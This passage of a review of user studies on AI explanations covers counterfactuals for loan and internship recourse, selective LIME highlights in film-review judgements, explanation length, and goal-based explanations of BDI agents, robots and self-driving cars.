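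People shown ranges answered 9.2 of the 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people shown single points. Guessing would have given between 4 and 5. The difference was very large and appeared on all three types of question. People shown ranges also rated their understanding higher, at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5. Presenting the explanations as number lines or as sentences made no significant difference to understanding, but people with number lines finished about two minutes faster.

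Much of the advantage arises because a range includes many points. The explanation stayed on the screen, so participants could often answer by checking whether each number fell inside the range. With a single point, even a careful reader may have been unable to work out some answers. The result shows that ranges are much more usable than points, but not that people with ranges had learned how the model worked. It also doesn't show how either would compare with attribution explanations, because no group saw them.

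An experiment by Bove and colleagues, which VanNostrand and colleagues cite, also suggests that a single counterfactual is not enough. People who saw several counterfactuals for a loan decision understood the system better than people who saw one.

### Reversing a refusal

Counterfactuals seem best suited to the task of changing an unfavourable decision, which researchers call recourse. Forrest and colleagues gave participants three refused loan applications and asked them to alter each one as little as possible so that a neural network would accept it. Some saw one or three counterfactuals, others saw LIME or SHAP scores with a chart or text, and a control group saw only the application.

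| Explanation | Successful changes |
|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 59–63% |
| Three counterfactuals | 63–67% |
| Attribution | 63–65% |
| None | 67% |

None of the differences were significant. This is surprising, because anyone who copied a counterfactual exactly would have succeeded. The control group probably did well because people already know that a lender prefers a higher income and a better credit grade, but they did not know how much to change. The network accepted applications that scored at least 0.5. Applications altered by people who saw counterfactuals scored closest to that threshold, and the control group's scored furthest from it. Counterfactuals therefore helped people avoid unnecessary changes, even though they did not make success more likely. Forrest and colleagues call the work preliminary, and most groups were too small to reveal a moderate difference in success.

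The smallest change that would alter a model's decision may be difficult for the person to make. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of an applicant who could get a loan by earning $10,000 more, but has to look after children and cannot take extra shifts. The algorithm doesn't have this information. If the applicant knew which other features mattered, they might find another way to qualify, such as using less of their credit limit.

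Upadhyay and colleagues built this problem into three experiments, each with about 100 participants. Participants acted as careers advisers to students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in four skills, and every course added one star. The adviser could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and had to get the student accepted as soon as possible because the student might lose their home. The model that decided on applications had data on the students' skills but not on the course timetable or the urgency.

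In the first experiment, a counterfactual gave one set of star ratings that would have been enough. The alternative, a list of reason codes, named the three most important skills in order, without numbers. Lenders already use similar lists to explain credit decisions. The courses suggested by the counterfactual fitted into two semesters in half of the tasks and took three in the other half, where a different set would have worked in two.

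The second experiment compared reason codes with attribution bars that also showed how much each skill counted. The third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side. It added tasks in which only one of the two counterfactuals fitted into two semesters. Its acceptance rates include these tasks, but the semester figures below exclude them.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, suggestion fits timetable | Semesters, suggestion does not fit |
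|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Attribution | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Participants did not get significantly more students accepted with one counterfactual than with reason codes. Students finished slightly sooner with the counterfactual when its suggestion fitted the timetable. Most participants also followed suggestions that did not fit, and those students took much longer. Reason codes made it easier to see that another skill could make up for one whose courses came too late. About three quarters of participants still preferred the counterfactual.

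Upadhyay and colleagues did not compare counterfactuals with attribution in the same experiment. But reason codes produced similar results in the first two experiments, which suggests that attribution would have led to faster acceptance than a single counterfactual when the suggestion did not fit. Attribution was slightly slower than reason codes in those tasks. Participants' comments suggest this was because some of them saw that one skill had a much longer bar and insisted on courses in it, even if these came late.

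Two counterfactuals raised acceptance by 16 points over reason codes, but did not help when neither fitted the student's timetable. The average semester counts exclude failed plans, which makes reason codes look better than they would if failures counted as delays. Whether an earlier start is worth a higher risk of rejection depends on the student's situation. Upadhyay and colleagues give more weight to speed because they made urgency part of the task.

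They also designed the timetable so that following the counterfactual would sometimes be a mistake. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does for real applicants. Reason codes also had an advantage, because the model used the same weights for every student and the list ranked those weights correctly. In a neural network, a feature's importance can differ from one applicant to the next, so a ranking may poorly predict the effect of a large change.

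On this evidence, counterfactuals suit people who want to reverse a particular decision and need to know how far to change something they can change. Ranges or several alternatives help them more than a single point does. People who need to find another way to reverse the decision, or to predict decisions about others, also need to know which features matter and by how much. Attribution gives at least part of that information, while a counterfactual omits most of it.

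## Selective explanations

A selective explanation omits the features that its recipient would probably not care about, so its designer needs to know something about the recipient as well as the model. A counterfactual explanation instead omits every feature that can stay the same while the prediction changes. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP can score hundreds of features, and most displays show only those with the highest scores. This selection depends only on the model. If a film-review classifier gives the word "this" a high score, the display includes it, although no reader would take it as a sign that the reviewer liked the film.

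### Relevance, abnormality and changeability

Lai and colleagues match each of their three criteria to the uses it suits.

| Criterion | What comes first | Example of a use |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Features the recipient considers important for the task | A loan officer assesses an applicant |
| Abnormality | Features the recipient would find surprising | An engineer looks for faults in the model |
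| Changeability | Features the recipient can change | An applicant wants to reverse a refusal |

Suppose the loan program also gave points for the applicant's postcode. A loan officer might consider the postcode irrelevant to repayment, so selection by relevance would leave it out. Selection by abnormality would put it first, because an engineer would want to know that the program uses it. An auditor checking for racial bias would find the postcode highly relevant, because it can stand in for race.

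Relevance and abnormality can therefore require opposite explanations of the same output. Lai and colleagues tested only relevance, so their results provide little evidence about the other two criteria.

### Greying out irrelevant words

Lai and colleagues asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI. They produced the selective explanations in five steps:

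1. They trained a classifier on only 200 reviews, so that it would make mistakes. It was right about 85.2% of the test reviews.
2. For each review, LIME found the ten words that contributed most to the classifier's answer. The screen highlighted words that counted towards a positive answer in blue and words that counted towards a negative one in red, with darker shades for larger contributions.
3. People marked the relevant words in ten sample reviews.
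4. The researchers trained a second, much smaller model on these marks to predict whether people would consider a new word relevant.
5. In each new review, the program greyed out the highlighted words that the second model classed as irrelevant.

The second model represents each word by 100 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. It gives each number a weight and calculates

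probability that the word is relevant = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + weighted sum of the word's numbers)),

where *b* is a constant. Somebody who marks "amazing" thereby also raises the probability for "wonderful". As examples of irrelevant words, the researchers used random words that nobody had marked. They did not rely on the words that people explicitly rejected, because people tended to reject any word that pointed against the review's overall verdict, such as a negative word in a positive review.

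The greyed-out words stayed legible, so users could still see that the classifier had relied on them. Removing them would have made the screen cleaner but hidden part of how the classifier worked.

The method judges each word without its context, which is a weakness. In the first experiment, "not" and "no" were among the top ten greyed-out words, although either can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a reviewer wrote "not good", the user might see "good" highlighted in blue and "not" in grey.

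### Two experiments with film reviews

In the first experiment, 118 people each judged the same 20 reviews. Half of the reviews were positive, and the AI was wrong about half of them. A control group saw the AI's answer with the original LIME highlights. The other two groups saw selective highlights based on their own input. One had written down the words they considered important in the sample reviews, and the other had agreed or disagreed with each word LIME highlighted.

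Selective explanations did not significantly change decision accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06). Both measures were slightly worse for participants who wrote their own words. These participants supplied an average of 11 different words, compared with 52 from those who responded to LIME's choices. They also favored positive words, and none of the ten they chose most often was negative. The resulting model was so poor that its top greyed-out words included "best" and "like".

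Both groups with selective explanations found the task more mentally demanding than the control group did, probably because they had to mark the sample reviews first. They also rated the AI as more useful and their own understanding as higher. The difference in understanding was significant for the group that responded to LIME's choices and borderline for the other (p = 0.05).

Lai and colleagues blame the lack of improvement partly on the choice of reviews, because two of the 20 accounted for a large share of the mistakes. Selective explanations reduced errors on those two but increased them on others. In the second experiment, with 161 people, the researchers therefore gave some participants randomly drawn reviews and others the original 20. They also removed the marking stage and used the same selective highlights for everyone, based on a majority vote of the people who had responded to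 LIME's choices in the first experiment.

The results for the randomly drawn reviews were much better. All three differences in the table are statistically significant.

| | Original highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Overreliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreement with the AI, right or wrong | 69.0% | 63.3% |

There was again no significant gain with the original 20 reviews, and the trend was slightly negative. A fixed set gives all groups equally difficult reviews, but the result may hold only for that set. Random reviews are a better guide to how the design would work in general. Even so, the evidence for better decisions comes from one comparison with about 40 people in each group, and nobody knows which kinds of review the design helps with.

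Perceived understanding rose with both sets of reviews, including the one where decisions did not improve. Workload, perceived usefulness and speed did not change significantly with either set. The higher usefulness ratings in the first experiment therefore probably came from participants' influence over the explanations rather than from the selection itself.

### The effect of a more accurate AI

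The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the experiment, but on only 15% of the full test set. Lai and colleagues included extra errors to study overreliance. Readers can use their figures to estimate the results at a lower error rate.

Half the advice was wrong, so decision accuracy is the average of the share of correct advice that people followed and the share of wrong advice that they rejected. People with the original highlights rejected 55.6% of the wrong advice (100 − 44.4). Their accuracy was 74.6%, so they must have followed 93.6% of the correct advice (2 × 74.6 − 55.6). The same calculation gives 95.1% for people with selective highlights.

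If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and people behave in the same way, then

accuracy with original highlights = *p* × 93.6% + (1 − *p*) × 55.6%

accuracy with selective highlights = *p* × 95.1% + (1 − *p*) × 68.5%.

| AI's own accuracy | Original highlights | Selective highlights | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 7.2 |
| 80% | 86.0% | 89.8% | 3.8 |
| 85.2% | 88.0% | 91.2% | 3.2 |
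| 95% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 2.1 |

The gain roughly halves when the AI is right 80% of the time. It doesn't become a loss at any accuracy, because people with selective highlights did at least as well on both correct and wrong advice. The two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested lacked this advantage. But when the AI is right 95% of the time, people would do better accepting every answer than using either kind of highlight.

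The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way. If they rarely caught it making a mistake, they might check it less, and overreliance could rise in both groups.

The experiment also had no group without AI and none that saw the AI's answers without highlights. Lai and colleagues chose this task partly because earlier research had found that explanations made people follow wrong answers more often. The selective design may therefore have reduced the harm from ordinary highlights without being better than no explanation. Fluent readers can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a film, so people working alone might have scored above 81.8%.

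### Understanding the AI or borrowing human knowledge

Lai and colleagues examined the highlights to look for the source of the improvement. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the original highlights supported the true answer, compared with 43.5% of the selective ones. The share barely changed when the AI was right, from 77.7% to 79.2%.

Suppose the AI mistakes a negative review for a positive one, and highlights five words in red as negative and nine in blue as positive. If three of the blue words are irrelevant, such as "this" and "to", greying them out leaves five red and six blue. Blue words still outnumber red ones, but by one instead of four, so the reader has more reason to look again.

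This works because the classifier's mistakes often come from words that people would not use as evidence. The marks from the first experiment record human knowledge about which words express an opinion. When the program uses them to grey out words, it passes some of that knowledge to the user, who can then make a better decision without learning anything new about the classifier.

Lai and colleagues suggest that greyed-out words can also warn the user, because they show where the classifier's reasons differ from a person's. A user who sees that most of the evidence for an answer is grey has good reason to doubt the answer.

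The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The only measure of understanding was participants' agreement with the statement that they had a good understanding of how the AI made its predictions. Asking them to predict the classifier's output could have shown whether they did. People who concluded that the classifier ignores words like "this" would do worse, because the classifier does use them. Two more comparison groups would also have helped. One could have seen the words that people consider relevant, without any LIME output, to measure the value of the human knowledge alone. The other could have seen the LIME highlights with the same number of words greyed out at random, to test whether a less cluttered screen was enough.

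Human judgments of relevance can also be wrong. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studied words that help a model recognise sentiment even though they seem unsuited to the task. "Problems" might indicate a positive product review if buyers often write that they had no problems. Without help, participants correctly judged whether such a word pointed to positive or negative sentiment only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With most of the interfaces that explained the words, they were right significantly more often. A program that selected words by perceived relevance would probably have greyed these words out, and users would have lost valid evidence and a chance to learn.

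### Other ways to choose what to show

For people who already know the task well, it may be more useful to show what they have missed. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a version of SHAP that does this. Instead of the AI's output, the new version, ILIV-SHAP, divides up the value of the information that the AI's prediction adds to the person's own decision:

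added value = best expected result using the person's decision and the AI's prediction − best expected result using the person's decision alone.

A loan officer, for example, may already refuse most applicants who have missed payments. Ordinary SHAP might give missed payments a high score because they strongly affect the AI's prediction. ILIV-SHAP would give them a low score because the officer has already taken them into account, and would give a higher score to any feature that helps the AI improve on the officer's judgment. Selection by relevance, by contrast, tends to favour the features that the officer already uses.

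*Explanations are a Means to an End* applied a similar idea to earlier experiments in which people judged the sentiment of texts with AI help. Most of the explanations contained useful information, but people's own judgments already reflected almost all of it. Researchers who ran this analysis before the experiments would have predicted that the explanations would not help. Judging film reviews is the same kind of task. The improvement that Lai and colleagues found fits this analysis if selective highlights helped mainly by misleading people less often.

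Showing people what they don't expect may also hold their attention. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the attention participants paid to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. If surprising explanations get more attention, a program that greys out every unexpected word may also make people less likely to study the explanation. None of these studies compared selection by relevance with selection by abnormality in a decision task.

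Changeability has more direct evidence, though only about preferences. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked people to compare options and used their choices to estimate how heavily each person weighted each feature. In a second session, participants saw 34 refused credit applications with suggested changes that would reverse the refusal. Some suggestions minimised the plain size of the changes, as in an ordinary counterfactual explanation. Others minimised

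weighted distance = sum over all features of (the person's weight × size of the change).

Participants chose the suggestions that were based on their own weights 80.2% of the time. When the researchers used one set of weights for everyone, most participants chose the weighted suggestions only 40% to 60% of the time. This supports Lai and colleagues' warning that input from a panel may not work for changeability, because people differ in what they can change. A panel can agree that the word "this" is irrelevant to judging a film, but working more hours may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. The study did not measure whether the personal suggestions helped anyone get credit sooner.

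A designer can also select features before training the model. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) chooses inputs that are both informative and easy to understand, and trains the model on those alone. The explanation then doesn't have to leave out confusing features, because the model never received them, but the model may lose accuracy if one of them was useful. The user evaluation compares ratings of explanations from models with five features, which can show whether people find the explanations clearer but not whether they make better decisions.

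Language models can select causes according to written instructions. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) uses them to turn the output of explanation methods into feedback for students that follows theories from the social sciences. Human experts and GPT-4o, another language model, answered questions about each text, such as whether it mentioned only a few causes, whether those causes were selected for their necessity, and whether the explanation was the most robust one. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and robust if it would have led to the same outcome in somewhat different circumstances. These checks can show that a text follows the theory, but not that students learn more from it.

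### Shorter and fuller explanations

Selection also makes explanations shorter, which could help by itself. However, the earliest of three experiments that varied the amount or complexity of an explanation suggests that complete explanations don't overburden people, contrary to Miller's view.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguished two ways to simplify an explanation. An explanation is less complete if it covers less of the system, and less sound if it describes the system less accurately. A selective explanation is less complete, but everything in it can still be true.

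The researchers gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each. The recommender first found suitable artists by looking for listeners with similar tastes. It then chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a set of yes-or-no rules about features such as tempo and loudness. Participants received one of four versions of the explanation on paper.

| Version | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the process | Understanding of the recommender |
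|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores |
| Simplified but complete | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average |
| Medium on both | A single tree | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | Among the lowest scores |

The sound and complete explanations led to the best understanding, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected them to overload people and the medium version to strike the best balance. People who received complete explanations were also more positive about whether the benefits justified the effort. Oversimplification damaged trust. The three lowest trust scores came from people whose explanations reduced each song choice to one feature, and one of them could not understand why loudness kept coming up.

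The measure of understanding favoured the fuller explanations. Scores depended on how many correct and incorrect statements participants made about the recommender, including how it chose artists, and only two groups had seen an overview of that process. The researchers also counted it as a mistake to describe the recommender as following a single tree, which is what the medium version showed. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it, so they had to study the explanations more carefully than most users would. With only four or five people per group, the result gives reason to doubt that shorter explanations are always better, but it can't establish that fuller ones are best.

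Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, ran a much larger test, with 398 people and models that predicted house prices. The simplest explanation gave each feature one weight, shown as a bar:

price = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The fullest version replaced each weight with a curve, so that an extra room could add more to the price of a small house than to that of a large one. Each feature needed its own line graph. A third version used curves only for the features where they mattered most, used bars for others, and left out the rest.

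People read the simple and mixed versions faster than the full one and remembered them better, with the simple version the easiest to remember. But when they had the explanation in front of them and had to say how much the price would change if one feature changed, they were most accurate with the full version, less accurate with the mixed version, and least accurate with the simple one.

Some of the difference may have come from the format, since a reader can take the answer straight from a line graph but has to multiply when using a bar. The participants were also unusually good with charts, because only people who scored at least 80% on a graph-reading test could continue, and most of the 1,858 who started the study failed it. Other users might benefit less from a page of line graphs.

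A short explanation can fail because it omits something or because it is inaccurate. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tried to keep explanations short while making them more accurate for unusual cases. Their AI also predicted house prices, and all the explanations multiplied four features by weights. The 160 participants saw one of four versions:

- One set of weights for all houses.
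- Separate sets for smaller and larger houses, divided at 2,500 square feet.
- A basic set for smaller houses, with additions to some of the weights for larger ones.
- A different set for each house, calculated with LIME.

The version with additions gives the usual rule and then only what is different about an unusual house, so it selects by something like abnormality. In one illustration, an extra 1,000 square feet of living area adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, and another $120,000 if the house is large.

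For each of 30 houses, participants predicted the AI's price before and after seeing the explanation, then learned the AI's actual price. Participants given one set of weights for all houses were wrong by an average of $270,000 in their first predictions, compared with $173,000 in the other three groups. The average house cost about $590,000. The single set of weights was the shortest explanation, and it did worst because it described the AI poorly.

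LIME described the AI most accurately, but its weights changed from house to house. Once participants could see the explanation, those with LIME predicted about as well as those with either version that distinguished smaller from larger houses. Before they saw it, their errors on large houses were about $105,000 greater. This matches the drop that Rawshan and colleagues found when they removed the attribution bars.

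This experiment is one of the few to show a simpler design beating attribution on a prediction test. But the version with additions did not lead to significantly better predictions than two complete sets of weights, so the benefit came from dealing with large houses separately, not from mentioning only the differences. People who learned from the version with additions were faster, needing about 47 seconds per prediction, compared with 56 seconds for those who had two sets or LIME. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly between any of the four versions, although accuracy and speed differed between some of them. The study also had no group that saw only the AI's prices, so it did not measure how much people learned from the feedback alone.

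Presenting information in stages is another way to avoid overload without leaving anything out. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared short and detailed descriptions of the data behind an AI system. People shown all the details at once did not consistently produce better critiques than people shown a summary. People who could open the details step by step took in much more information and reported a mental load similar to that of people with a summary.

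People still preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable with them. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) tested explanations of meeting schedules, and users likewise preferred shorter versions, more strongly when the difference in length was greater. Participants' comments in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) suggest that such preferences, like those for selected features, are not universal.

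Researchers still lack a rule for how long an explanation should be. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) makes this point about prototypes, the typical examples used to explain how a model classifies data in tables. Highly accurate methods often need more prototypes than a person can keep in mind, and the paper calls for experiments on how the number of prototypes affects users' speed and performance. The three experiments on length and complexity suggest that the right length will depend on the task, because an explanation has to be short if people must remember it but can be more detailed if they can keep it in view.

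## Explaining an agent's actions by its goals, beliefs and preferences

An agent such as a delivery robot chooses a series of actions, many of which make sense only as steps towards a goal. Explanations that cite the agent's goals are easiest to produce for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose design follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. In these programs, a belief is a stored statement about the world, a desire is a state that the agent should bring about, and an intention is a plan it has committed to.

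### Reading an explanation off a tree of goals

The programmer arranges the agent's options as a tree, with the main goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the bottom. Some goals require every branch beneath them, and others require only one. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that gets coffee:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in this order)
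    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Fetch own card, if the agent has one
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if there is one to borrow
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (go there, take a pod, get the coffee)
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money (go there, pay, get the coffee)

Suppose the agent fetches its own card. It also has money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann is out. To explain the action, the program climbs the tree and collects three kinds of factor:

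1. The goals above the action. It skips "choose one" goals, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. The beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out another option.
3. The agent's preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings, between the option it took and others that were available.

This gives six factors. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than borrowing one, only two remain.

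| Factor | Kind | Kept when the foil is borrowing a card |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Goal | No |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Preference | Yes |

Both ways of getting a card belong to the plan for kitchen coffee, so the reasons for choosing that plan apply equally to both and can't explain a choice between them.

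The number of factors a foil removes from the explanation depends on where the two actions diverge in the tree. If the user asks why the agent didn't set off for the shop, the paths divide at the top, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. If the user names no foil, the program combines the explanations for every possible foil, which also gives six factors for this action.

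Contrastive explanations can leave out more when the tree is larger. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared full and contrastive explanations. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant.

The same tree chooses the action and supplies the explanation, so the explanation cannot include a goal that the program lacks. But Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that two different trees can produce identical behaviour and different explanations. They therefore advise programmers to give the agent goals and beliefs that are meaningful to users. Agents that learn by trial and error have no such tree, and researchers have used causal chains to explain some of them instead.

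### Early tests of goals against beliefs

The first user tests examined which factors people wanted explanations to include. These tests grew out of training simulations, in which a trainee works with virtual colleagues and has to understand why they act as they do. Harbers and colleagues review three of the tests.

In the first study, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a fire on board a ship and then explained 12 of the virtual characters' actions. Their 88 written explanations each had only one or two elements, and the researchers could class every element as a goal or a belief. When the instructors chose from ready-made explanations, they picked a goal about three quarters of the time.

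In the second test, from *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010), 20 people with no knowledge of firefighting read about a house fire and chose the most useful explanation for each of 16 actions by the leading firefighter. In the third test, from *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010), 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of 11 actions by a virtual cook. Each of three groups of ten saw only one kind of explanation.

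The table shows the novices' choices and the cooks' average usefulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. "Next step" means explaining an action by what the agent was going to do afterwards.

| Type of action | Novices: goal | Novices: belief | Novices: next step | Cooks: goal | Cooks: belief | Cooks: next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several required steps, in any order | 41% | 50% | 9% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
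| One of several alternatives | 16% | 85% | 0% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| A step in a fixed sequence | 57% | 34% | 10% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| A step taken only under certain conditions | 4% | 97% | 0% | – | – | – |

Novices overwhelmingly chose beliefs when the firefighter had alternatives or acted only under certain conditions. In these cases, a belief shows what was different about the situation, which an observer may not be able to work out. The navy instructors and the cooks, who knew their tasks, tended to choose goals. Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices learn more from beliefs because they are harder to infer, and that experts may not realise how easily a trainee can guess the goal. But the three tests also differed in the task, the tree and the choice of explanations, so they can't show that expertise caused the difference.

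The cooks rated none of the single-element explanations highly. When Broekens and colleagues let them choose from the whole tree, they picked 1.7 elements on average, often combining a belief with a goal.

Frank Kaptein and colleagues compared children with adults in a 2017 study, which reappears in *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020). At a camp for children with type 1 diabetes, a small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional boy called Jimmy. For each action, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents chose between an explanation that gave the robot's belief and one that gave its goal. For example, when the robot told Jimmy to take dextrose for low blood sugar, the belief was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct it, and the goal was to teach him how to cope.

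Both children and adults preferred explanations by goals. Of nine choices, the median was six goals for children (67%) and seven for adults (78%). This difference of one choice was significant (p = 0.042), but it gives only slight support for designing different explanations for children and adults. Participants also sat in small groups in which everyone saw the actions in the same order, so their answers may not have been fully independent. Kopecka, Such and Luck have since examined how other user characteristics, including how rational and autonomous users consider a domestic robot, affect the perceived usefulness of explanations by goals, beliefs or both.

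These tests left out preferences, although Malle counts what people value among their reasons. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a survey in which participants imagined that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket although they usually walked or cycled home. They ranked five explanations built from different combinations of factors. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. The most popular explanation combined beliefs with a preference.

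The explanation that gave only a preference ranked about level with the longest one, so the kind of factor seems to have mattered more than the number, although Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single factor are too short. The preference was also the most informative factor, because users learned from it that the bus was quicker than walking and that the assistant believed speed mattered most to them. It was already contrastive, since a preference always ranks one option above another.

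### Contrastive and full explanations of the same action

Winikoff's 2026 experiment tested whether people benefit from the shorter, contrastive explanations. It used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Software generated the explanations from goal trees, and Winikoff put them into English. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third learned only what the system had done.

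Winikoff collected 161 responses and analysed 104, about 35 per group. He excluded 30 people for failing at least one attention check and another 27 for giving inconsistent answers to the short and long questions about trust. Excluding people by their answers about trust is risky when trust is also a main outcome, because the groups may have lost different kinds of participants.

At the end, everyone saw both explanations for all six scenarios and said which they preferred.

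| Action | Reasons in the full version | Contrastive version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone flies towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the station | Full |
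| Drone hands over supplies | 7 | It is with the responder, holding supplies not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| Drone flies towards the depot | 7 | It is not at the depot and has no supplies | No significant preference |

The spatula explanation is for a user who wonders why the robot did not toss the pancake. A user who wonders why it flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was ready, which only the full version mentioned. Winikoff suggests that this mismatch explains the preference. The charging explanation has a similar fault because it gives the reason for flying to the station instead of charging on the spot, but omits that the drone's battery was low. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

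None of the six contrastive explanations mentioned a goal, because the program removed the goals that the fact and the foil shared, and they shared all of them. The experiment therefore compared beliefs alone with a mixture of goals and beliefs. Neither version included a preference, the factor that participants in the 2023 survey liked most.

Participants trusted the robot and the drone more when explanations were contrastive rather than full. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009), while median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). Participants did not rate contrastive explanations as significantly higher in quality or closer to the right level of detail. With contrastive explanations, perceived understanding was higher in one scenario, and confidence that the system had acted correctly was higher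 in two. Winikoff tested each of these outcomes in all six scenarios, so the isolated results near p = 0.04 are weak evidence.

Neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust without an explanation was 3.33 for one system and 3.5 for the other, higher than with full explanations and no higher than with contrastive ones. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from none. Their advantage over full explanations may therefore be that they avoided the loss of trust that full explanations caused.

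Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce confidence, but length alone does not account for the pattern. Confidence fell in the spatula and charging scenarios, where the full explanations gave four reasons, but did not fall significantly in the scenarios about handing over supplies and flying to the depot, where they gave seven. The wording may have contributed, since the full explanation for the spatula listed both a desire to cook pancakes and a desire to make pancakes.

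All the outcomes were self-reported. More trust was appropriate because the robot and the drone behaved sensibly in every scenario, but this also means the experiment can't show whether a contrastive explanation would help people notice a bad decision. Such explanations could also raise trust in a system that makes mistakes.

### Purpose in explanations of vehicles and robots

A self-driving car need not contain a tree of goals, but people may still explain its behaviour as if it had goals. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, a paper presented at a conference in 2025, tested this with 14 short driving scenarios. First, 54 people explained a car's behaviour in their own words, following instructions that called for one of three kinds of explanation:

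- Purpose-based explanations say why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal.
- Mechanistic explanations say how events influenced the car.
- Counterfactual explanations describe changes to the scenario that would have made the car act differently.

Another 382 people then rated the explanations without knowing the instructions behind them. They judged purpose-based explanations significantly better than counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose, the higher people rated its quality and trustworthiness, and perceived purpose predicted these ratings better than any other perceived feature. Participants were as likely to mention mental states when they thought a machine was driving as when they thought a person was.

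This differs from the alcohol-limit experiments, in which people were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that counterfactuals suit simple rules but leave out what matters about a planned action. When a car stops for pedestrians, "If they had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" identifies the cause. The reason is given by a different counterfactual, "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them", which describes the result of a different action by the car. The instructions for counterfactuals covered only the first kind.

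The comparison also mixes purpose with contrast, since people writing purpose-based explanations had to say why the car took these actions "over different actions". Because people wrote the explanations after watching the scenarios, the ratings show which explanations seem good, but not whether they correctly describe any driving software. For example, an observer might think a car slowed down out of caution when the cause was a sensor fault.

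Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) generated explanations from a robot's own planning model in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*. They showed 100 online workers the robot's planned routes across three maps, with seven versions of the explanation. The simplest only described a move, such as "We move east at grid 10." Others added that the move led to the shortest route, or to the most flexible one. These explanations state what the move achieves but name no alternative, although Chen and colleagues call them contrastive.

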